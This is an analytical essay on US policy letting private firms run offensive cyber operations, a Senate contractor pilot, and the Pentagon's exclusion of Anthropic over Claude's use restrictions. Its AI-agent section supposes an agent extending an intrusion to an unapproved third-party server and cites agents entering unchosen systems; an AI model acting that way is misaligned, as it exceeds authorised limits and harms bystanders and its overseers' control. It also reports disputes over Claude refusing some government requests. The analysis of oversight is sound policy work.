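President Trump's memorandum of August 12, 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, creates a programme in which private companies take part in cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The administration's cyber strategy had promised five months earlier to "unleash the private sector", but Lawfare observed that it did not authorise companies to run such operations. The National Coordination Center, a federal body established under a 2025 executive order, manages the programme, with one executive director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The programme covers effects operations and secret access to collect information, which the memorandum calls "cyber surveillance".

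To go after a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, Ledgate would have to be a US company and sign a contract with one of the two departments. The entry standards include technical proficiency, "proven performance of cyber operations", secure premises, vetted staff and reliability. They therefore require a capability that would disqualify Ledgate under a ban on firms that hold it. The rules must leave room for small specialist firms as well as large ones.

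To find a target, Ledgate may sign commercial agreements with businesses that share information about threats and with federal, state or local agencies that identify them, but it must disclose all these agreements to the Center. A bank that had lost money to the gang could supply the lead, and Ledgate would write the proposal. Officials make the decision, but they choose among options proposed by a firm that has an interest in more operations.

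A gang qualifies as a target if it is foreign, commits cybercrime against American interests, and is neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor wholly under one's direction. Officials must assume that it is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reads the memorandum as expressly forbidding operations against state-associated groups. The text, however, permits targeting a gang that a foreign intelligence service pays and protects but does not wholly direct. Many groups have partial state ties of this kind, and CSIS itself notes that Russian criminals and state hackers overlap extensively and that some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. An American company could therefore easily end up attacking people whom a foreign government regards as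 its own.

Ledgate submits its plan as a "package" on a standard template. Other agencies check that the plan will not disrupt their operations, and the Justice Department reviews whether any part of it needs a court's permission. Before each operation, the executive directors must coordinate with each other and give Ledgate written approval and direction.

The two directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This bar does not cover operations with only a small chance of causing a death, and it permits a great deal of economic damage. It also applies only to the directors. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's client note, treats the bar as a hard limit, but the memorandum's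 public text does not address whether a more senior official could approve such an operation under some other authority.

The departments may require Ledgate to post a bond of at least $1 million, or put that amount in escrow, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Privateers, the private ships that states once authorised to attack enemy vessels, also posted bonds, but the Montreux Document recommends that states consider performance bonds for ordinary security contractors, such as embassy guard companies. Aspen Digital therefore reads too much into the bond when it treats it as evidence that the government is really licensing privateers.

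If Ledgate discovers that an operation has gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop, limit the use of whatever it wrongly collected, and notify the Center at once. The only examples given are operations that reach a US person, a computer in the United States, or a system that a US person controls. A hospital in Germany would be covered only by the general words about exceeding approved limits. If Ledgate comes to believe that an approved operation may kill someone, the memorandum requires it to notify the Center immediately but does not expressly require it to stop. The operating procedures should add that requirement.

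The Center must evaluate each company at least once a year. The directors must also report on the whole programme to two White House officials within 180 days, by early February 2027, and annually after that. The memorandum does not require them to send these reports to Congress.

#### Procedures that have yet to appear

Most of these safeguards depend on operating procedures that the directors were supposed to establish within 60 days, by October 11. No operation may go ahead without them. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still preparing the program and that payment and protections for companies were unresolved. The departments do not appear to have published any procedures since, and they may never publish all of them, because parts must conform to a classified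 annex.

The procedures will also have to specify who carries out the operations. Mayer Brown points to a phrase about operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that companies might only propose targets and build tools for federal staff to use. But the memorandum also defines participating companies as firms authorised "to conduct cyber operations", and a duty to stop makes little sense for a company that isn't running any. The text fits better with companies conducting operations themselves, which would make Ledgate an operator.

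That reading is harder to square with the 2011 policy letter. Written approval of every package largely satisfies the discretion test. But the memorandum describes the operations as part of investigations and intelligence work by federal law enforcement, and the letter reserves the direct conduct of criminal investigations to the government. A company that secretly searches a suspect's server for evidence looks rather like an investigator. The government would answer that its own agents conduct the investigation and the company assists, as contractors already do. That answer is plausible if agents direct the search as it happens, but much weaker if they only approve it beforehand and read the results a month later.

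### The Senate's pilot for Cyber Command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a different scheme into its annual defence policy bill. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* describes a pilot programme in which contractors would use their own computers and networks to get into foreign systems, under the direction and authority of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. They could gain access but not cause effects. Congress was still negotiating the bill in late November and could change or drop the pilot.

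| | Programme against criminal groups | Senate pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Presidential memorandum, signed August 2026 | Provision in a bill that Congress has not passed |
| Who directs the companies | Justice and Homeland Security | Cyber Command |
| Likely targets | Foreign gangs that no government wholly directs | Systems that the military might want to attack, including those of rival states |
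| Breaking in | Allowed with written approval | Allowed under military direction |
| Disrupting or destroying | Allowed, short of likely death, serious injury or a use of force | Not allowed |

A company could therefore do more damage under the law enforcement programme than under the military one. The difference makes some sense, because an effects operation against a rival state is much closer to combat than wiping a gang's server is. According to Breaking Defense, letting contractors carry out effects operations for the military would require Congress to act and the Pentagon to change its policies.

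It is debatable how much restricting firms to gaining access achieves. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, compares secret access to unlocking a door without permission, which is a minor trespass rather than a burglary. But he concedes that it differs from gathering intelligence, because whoever gains access has taken a step towards causing an effect. Herbert Lin of Stanford University imagines North Korea digging a tunnel into South Korea and sending nobody through it, in which case South Korea would respond before learning what the tunnel was for.

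Lin's comparison is better, at least for access to systems that a country's army or power supply depends on, because the target cannot tell from the break-in whether the intruder plans to watch or to destroy. Still, the line between access and effects is useful inside the American government, because it keeps the decision to cause damage with officers who answer for it. La Rue (2022), in *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain*, instead proposed that contractors support every phase of an operation, but only in short-term operations and in the "gray zone" of hostile activity below open war. Commanders would get more help, but they would have to judge in advance whether an operation would stay below the level of war, which is often the hardest thing to predict.

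### Scarce operators and slow approvals

Supporters of both schemes point to a shortage of personnel. Breaking Defense reports that some experts estimate China has ten times as many cyber personnel as the United States. Getting into a well-defended system can take months or years, and the intruder must then keep access as the owner installs updates. Lin explains that the President usually has the option of attacking a system only if someone has already got into it, and that Cyber Command cannot get into every system the President might want to attack. Two former military cyber commanders argue that contractors could handle the daily upkeep, which would free military staff to carry out attacks.

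The shortage of skilled operators is real, but the officers who would supervise contractors come from the same small group. Another former commander told Breaking Defense that overseeing the pilot would take significant attention from humans, not AI. The scheme saves labour only if one officer can properly supervise several contractor teams. AI worsens the problem because models can now do much of the skilled work of an intrusion for very little money. The government may soon have more than enough human and AI operators but too few people who can judge what they are about to do.

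Speed is the supporters' other main argument. Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, says a contractor with a good new tool could use it at once on its own infrastructure, whereas the military would first have to write requirements and buy it, which is a long process. He is probably right about the tools, but speed is a weaker argument for the programme against criminals, where the delay comes from deciding whom to attack. CSIS, which broadly supports the programme, warns that separating criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have gone. It wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets in advance. That would help, although the directors would still have to approve each operation. Mayer Brown also asks how the programme will increase the number of operations, given that the government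 already buys cyber tools and support from contractors and the memorandum provides no new money.

### Retaliation and civilian status

Gangs may retaliate against companies that attack them. CSIS reports that firms fear for their employees, particularly if the programme targets Mexican drug cartels, which the administration includes among transnational criminal organisations. *Private Sector Hackers*, by the law firm Steptoe, adds that hostile states working with criminals could escalate their own campaigns, and that the resulting attacks could affect companies both inside and outside the programme.

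The usual reply is that defence contractors are already targets. Chinese hackers reportedly stole plans for the F-35 fighter from Lockheed Martin's network. Firms also join voluntarily, and CSIS wants the Justice Department and the FBI to plan for protecting their staff. These points reasonably address the risk to the volunteers, but not the risk to a hospital or water company that a gang attacks instead because its defences are weaker. A programme that pays volunteers to accept a risk should also count the risk to everyone else.

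A second objection concerns the law of war, which protects civilians and their property unless they take part in the fighting. Gary Brown, Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, warns that contractors who run operations from their own infrastructure could turn it into a legitimate military target. If Ledgate ran military intrusions from the data centre that also served the health agency's claims summariser, an enemy could claim the right to attack the building. Supporters can answer that these rules apply only in armed conflict, and that pursuing ransomware gangs is ordinarily police work. This largely answers the objection to the August programme, but it does little to answer the objection to the Senate pilot, whose whole purpose is to prepare for conflict with states like China. Congress could reduce the danger cheaply by requiring contractors to keep military work on separate infrastructure.

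Brown also worries about precedent, because the United States has long urged other governments to leave civilian infrastructure alone. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* calls China's revision of its defence mobilisation law, 16 days after the memorandum, a "similar move". The timing is poor evidence that China was reacting, since governments rarely draft and pass a law that quickly. Russia, and China to a lesser extent, were using private hackers long before either document. Brown's point is stronger as a claim that American diplomats will find it harder to complain about such hacking.

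In response to worries about weak supervision, Moore says that military operators would keep direct control under the pilot, unlike in schemes where companies hunt hackers independently. But they can exercise that control only if someone can see what the contractor is doing on equipment the government does not own. The former commander who worried about oversight also warned that secret methods could be exposed on such equipment. Congress has no defined role in the August programme, and CSIS notes that nobody has settled which committees should oversee it. Avant's work on armed contractors suggests that this will favour the executive over the legislature.

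Supervision also matters more if the most careful firms stay away. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies large enough to operate at scale will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found most chief executives and boards unprepared and unwilling to fight adversaries such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards or Russia's security service, though they might worry less about gangs. The firms that sign up may be small, in need of work and dependent on one customer, which gives them the strongest reason to propose doubtful targets.

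### Whether participating firms could be sued

A company that breaks into computers needs protection from prosecution and from lawsuits. The main US hacking statute, under which the company could be prosecuted, exempts the authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Mayer Brown points out that the memorandum borrows this language to bring companies under the exception as agents of the government. The argument is reasonable as long as the company stays within its orders. The exception has no effect on foreign law, so an engineer who broke into a server in Romania could still face charges there.

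Lawsuits are less predictable, because government contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity. Under the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Yearsley*, a contractor is not liable for doing what the government validly authorised and directed it to do. In *Campbell-Ewald* (2016), the Court made clear that a contractor loses that protection if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. In *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) warn firms in the new programme not to rely on this protection.

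Suppose Ledgate has written approval to wipe a gang's server and does exactly that. If the gang's landlord sues, Ledgate can produce the approval and has a good defence. Now suppose Ledgate's software spreads from the server to an American clinic and deletes patient records. The approval did not cover the clinic, so the defence is weakest where the harm to an innocent party is greatest. If the approval was vague, both sides could argue for years over whether it covered the clinic. Detailed approvals would therefore protect careful firms as well as the public.

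When companies act for the government, Mayer Brown expects courts to attribute their conduct to the state, which would also subject them to constitutional limits on searches and to surveillance statutes. A firm that comes across an American's email has few constitutional duties if it is acting privately, but may need a warrant if it is working as a federal agent.

The government could promise to cover a company's losses, but only within limits. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that agencies generally cannot give open-ended indemnities, because these might commit money that Congress has not authorised. There is an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks, usually those involving work such as nuclear projects and weapons. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers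 hacking.

CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection at first and reconsider after a year. That would attract the large firms that now hesitate. But it would leave innocent victims with nobody to sue, and accidents seem most likely in the first year, when the procedures are new and the companies inexperienced. Congress could instead have the government compensate victims and recover the money from any company that exceeded its approval. This would protect firms that followed orders and still give the others a reason to take care.

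### When a model chooses the steps

The memorandum does not mention AI. It directs the Center to use automation to "streamline Program elements", which seems to mean administrative work rather than attacks, but companies will bring their own AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* predicts that autonomous tools will quickly outpace human oversight, and that a firm could lose its bond or face civil claims if its agent exceeds approved limits. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 provides for AI agents "subject to human review and legal controls", according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. Human review could mean approving each action beforehand or checking the logs afterward.

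The state can let a model choose the steps of an operation and still make the decision itself. Officials who approve a human team's plan also leave many steps to the team, and the discretion test allows this if the officials have set limits and keep overseeing the work. How much the plan leaves open matters more than whether a person or a model fills in the rest. If the directors approve the deletion of certain files from three named servers this week, the decision is still theirs even if Ledgate's agent chooses its way in, but if they approve only "disrupting the gang", the agent decides whom to attack.

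Even a precise plan can fail once the operation begins. Ledgate's agent might find that the gang has moved to a fourth server that it shares with a dental practice. A human operator would probably stop and call someone. The agent might do the same, or it might treat the fourth server as part of the job, as agents did in 2026 when they entered systems that nobody had chosen. The company has to stop only once it *discovers* that the operation has gone beyond the plan, and an agent could finish long before anyone noticed.

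Technical limits would help more than a duty to report. Ledgate could confine its agent to a list of approved addresses and require it to get permission before adding another. But intruders often reach a target through other machines, which they cannot always identify beforehand. A strict list would therefore rule out some useful operations, while a loose one would let the agent choose its own route through third parties' computers.

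Approval can also become a formality. A company whose agents find targets with little effort could send the directors hundreds of packages, which another model might summarise for them. An official would sign each one but might understand very few. The 2011 policy letter's rule for critical functions is the best available safeguard because it requires an agency to have enough expert staff to keep control of the work, whatever the contract allows. The Center could apply this rule by approving no more operations than its own experts can properly examine.

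The missile-defence statute suggests where to require a human decision, since it reserves targeting and the order to engage but leaves the rest of the system to engineers. A similar rule for hacking would require an official to approve each target and each effect, while a model could choose how to get in. The extra approval would add little delay to most military operations, because the intruder normally waits for an order after gaining access, sometimes for years. The delay would matter more while a gang is stealing a bank's money. Officials could approve a few reversible measures in advance for such cases, such as blocking the gang's traffic, but still require their approval for each deletion.

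The Pentagon already has a procedure for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Toh explains that senior leaders must review such weapons before development begins, and that the 2026 defence act requires Congress to be notified of any waiver. An AI agent that moves from an approved server to others it has found selects targets in much the same sense, but the public text of the August memorandum does not require a comparable review.

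## Barring a supplier that controls its product after delivery

An AI company can shape a government operation without taking part in it, because it trains the model to refuse some tasks and can change those refusals with each new version. An agency that relies on the model therefore has to trust the company for as long as it uses the model. If the agency loses that trust, it may want to exclude the company as an unreliable supplier, even if the company has broken no law and holds no dangerous capability.

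In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under two supply chain statutes. A court in California struck down one exclusion in August, and a court in Washington upheld the other in September.

### The two supply chain statutes

Congress enacted the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. National security systems include those used in intelligence, in commanding forces and in weapons.

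Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary of Defense must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must then tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures were considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not give the supplier a hearing before the exclusion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this is presumably because most of the adversaries Congress had in mind were foreigners with no right to a hearing.

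The newer statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Pentagon used the part codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713, which heads of civilian agencies can also use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes its definition of supply chain risk, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage certain information technology, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Much as under the older statute, the action must be necessary and there must be no less intrusive alternative. An agency normally has to notify the supplier and consider its response before acting, but can act at once if it finds an urgent national security interest.

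| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | Secretary of Defense | Head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Supplier's chance to respond first | None in the statute | Yes, unless the agency finds urgency |
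| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

An exclusion under section 3252 also covers subcontractors, but only on work for national security systems. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade that by some other means.

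FASCSA orders apply to contractors through two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a firm whose contract includes these clauses may have to find out where Anthropic's products are used in its government work, even indirectly. It may also have to report what it finds and stop using the products if the Pentagon tells it to. A contractor that has never dealt with Anthropic could have to ask whether one of its suppliers built something on Claude. The order may also cover a contractor's own administration, such as its payroll, depending on the case.

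### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

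In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that term included in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

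According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon replied that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. This argument is serious because the disputed uses were by definition lawful, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also had practical complaints. He said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the military could phone the company in real time to request an exception. His other complaints were that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

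On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

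The formal justification came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk memorandum March 2, and Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says it received the FASCSA determination itself on March 19, ten days after it sued.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Part of her evidence came from the government's own documents, including a memorandum in which Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Anthropic had also kept the same restrictions for two years without anyone in the department recording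 a supply chain concern.

Judge Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Anthropic can make changes only by training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving.

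The government then dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier as technology than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining basis was that it no longer trusted the company.

The Pentagon had also neglected the statute's procedures. It asserted in its papers that no milder measure would do, but did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the ban. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. But Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and she rejected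 Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The finding of retaliation is easier to dispute than the rest. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to whether the company signed. This fits the government's account that the contract term caused the exclusion. Judge Lin replied that even the threat came only after weeks of press coverage. The breadth of the measures is better evidence for her finding, because a dispute over autonomous weapons does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

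In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the exclusion. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which the ruling allows, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's order to contractors.

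### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend it, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military purchases in wartime. On September 25 the same three judges voted two to one to uphold the designation.

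#### The majority on manipulation and motive

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote in the majority opinion that Anthropic "manipulates" the design and operation of Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the word implied a bad motive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. The majority replied that the word also has a neutral sense. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

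The majority also found evidence that the risk was real. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, in the opinion's words (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov once it was deployed. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whose lawyers criticise the ruling.

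On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found that the cause was its refusal to accept a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. On procedure, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic's later response had not changed the Secretary's mind. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the exclusion and its rationale, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account that it received the determination 15 days after the notice.

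The two courts interpreted "supply chain risk" under different statutes, so both interpretations can be right, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court on that point. But the courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and at least one of them is wrong about that, because both were explaining the same decision, made by the same official on the same day.

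The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". That reading is defensible, but sabotaging a product or adding a malicious function to it would already count as arranging or controlling it. Congress would then have had little reason to list those acts separately, let alone to include the word "maliciously".

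The evidence of past refusals also seems weaker in Judge Lin's account. The CDC had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The executive who asked about the military operation did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A military can reasonably act on a risk before it causes a failure in combat, but these incidents are weak grounds for a sudden and complete ban.

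#### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had read the statute too broadly. In her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that contractors must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

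The words "any person" are a difficulty for her argument about purpose, because Congress chose them eight years after writing "an adversary" in the older statute. Her warning about the choice is harder to answer. A supplier that loses a negotiation normally loses the contract, but after this ruling it may also lose its business with every other firm that works for the Pentagon, at least the business connected to that work.

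#### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected to the lack of procedure, argued that the decision conflicts with the circuit's own due process precedents, and repeated its retaliation claim. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that the company warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

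The due process argument has some recent support. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case about the Chinese firm Hesai, that before labelling a company a national security risk the government must warn it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Judge Lin relied on that decision.

Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, though the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on November 18 the government urged the judges to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. That is hard to accept, because the ruling defines a central term in a government-wide statute. The FASCSA designation remains in force in the meantime, though civilian agencies may use Claude. National Law Review's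 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the designation as an active obligation.

### Excluded for restricting use

The Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic for holding a dangerous capability. It had used Claude under a policy that permitted offensive cyber operations, and it wanted fewer limits on the model. In April, while the FASCSA designation was in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, the model that broke through a simulated company network in British government tests. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already deploying Mythos. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the government's continuing work with Anthropic too limited to matter.

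The case therefore does not support a ban on firms that hold these capabilities, and it shows how the two kinds of exclusion can conflict. Suppose that Ledgate, the invented AI firm, trains its cyber tools never to attack a hospital's network. The military command learns that an enemy is directing troops from inside a hospital, which can make an attack lawful, and asks Ledgate to remove the refusal. Someone worried about private firms holding offensive capabilities would count the refusal in Ledgate's favour. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, the same refusal is a reason to exclude Ledgate and would make a competitor with no safeguards look like the safer supplier.

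The command's worry would still be legitimate, because officers who hadn't been told about the refusal might discover it during the attack. An agency can reasonably treat an undisclosed restriction as a defect, and even a disclosed one may make a product unsuitable. But because Ledgate disclosed its restriction, the command can plan around it or buy something else. A test that ignores why a supplier restricts its product should at least depend on whether the supplier told the customer.

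### Would the test reach every supplier that can update its product?

Taken alone, the majority's definition covers nearly every software maker. Anyone who writes a program arranges how it works, and anyone who supplies updates can change it later. Every major AI laboratory also trains its models to refuse some requests, so OpenAI and Google "manipulate" their models in this sense as much as Anthropic does.

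Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer test the ruling on two other suppliers: a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection, and a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service if the government does not pay. The first example overstates the danger, because FASCSA covers information technology, not logistics services. The second is fair, because a cloud provider can switch off a service within minutes, which is more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov on military systems.

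An agency also has to find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary, and that nothing milder is reasonably available. The Pentagon could cite a supplier's announcement of which lawful uses it would not support, and its past refusals. It would have less evidence against an office software company that had never objected to anything. So the ruling mainly threatens suppliers that can change their products and have told the government that some uses are unacceptable. They are a much smaller group than all suppliers that can change their products, but they include the most candid ones.

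The limits on the power depend on whether judges enforce the requirement about milder measures. The Pentagon had several available. It could have

- kept the version of Claude it had already tested and declined any replacement
- arranged a second supplier for critical systems
- let its agreement with Anthropic lapse
- told contractors, through their contracts, not to use Claude in weapons.

None of these options is perfect. A frozen model grows outdated, and testing may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The Pentagon also argued, correctly, that ending its own purchases would not remove Claude from contractors' products. But it could have addressed that with a contract clause, and Michael did not raise the problem in his memorandum. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument on this point. If later courts do the same,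 an agency will be able to exclude almost any software supplier it has quarrelled with.

### Telling a security judgment from punishment

Officials seldom admit to punishing a critic, and judges know less than the military about military risk. In this case officials were unusually frank, so Judge Lin could rely on their public statements. A future Secretary could punish a supplier quietly, and a court would then need other evidence.

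Judge Lin found some of the government's conduct inconsistent with real fear. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the Pentagon needed the company. Whether this conduct was inconsistent depends on what the Pentagon feared. Negotiating made sense if it feared only that Claude would refuse lawful orders, since a contract without the restrictions might remove most of that risk, but not if it feared sabotage. The government argued that it faced both risks. It also told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said, a risk that signing would not have removed.

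The reach of a measure is better evidence, because a court can compare it with the stated risk without second-guessing military experts. Removing Claude from weapons systems fits a worry about weapons, but banning contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, including a caterer's use of Claude to write menus, does not. American law similarly gives the government more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer, by ending a contract, than when it uses its power to regulate. Judge Lin found that these measures went far beyond a customer's decisions, and that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient standard for the government as a customer. The FASCSA order alone is narrower and so looks more like a customer's choice, which may partly explain why the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government.

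Courts can also consider who assessed the risk and when. Here the opposing negotiator wrote the assessment one business day after the announcement. An assessment by an intelligence official with no part in the contract talks, completed before any announcement, would deserve much more deference. The procedural requirements therefore matter even when a judge suspects that the outcome would have been the same. If an agency can skip them and later argue that they would have changed nothing, as the Pentagon successfully did in Washington, a court loses some of its best evidence of what the agency was thinking.

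Finally, a court could ask how the agency treats suppliers that pose the same risk but keep quiet. The Pentagon conceded that every frontier model is opaque. If it feared hidden behaviour in all such models, it should have imposed the same tests or limits on each one.

If a court wrongly overrules the Pentagon, soldiers may be left with a tool that fails them, unless the Pentagon remains free to stop using it. Wrongly deferring to the Pentagon may help to ruin a company and silence others. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm.

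### British and European grounds for exclusion

Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body may exclude a supplier that it considers a threat to national security, although a local council needs a minister's agreement first. The supplier does not have to be an adversary, and its motive is not part of the test. A British minister could therefore probably reach the same conclusion as Hegseth about a model that refuses lawful military tasks, if the refusals put an operation at risk.

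Britain's procedure for a wider ban has more safeguards. A minister who wants to put a supplier on the central debarment list must first investigate and let the supplier respond. The supplier can then ask a court to suspend the listing before it takes effect, and can appeal against it. The minister can also limit a national security listing to particular kinds of contract, so Britain could bar a model from weapons contracts while its health service kept using it. But the Act exempts some sensitive national security contracts, so these safeguards may not apply where a dispute like Anthropic's is most likely to arise.

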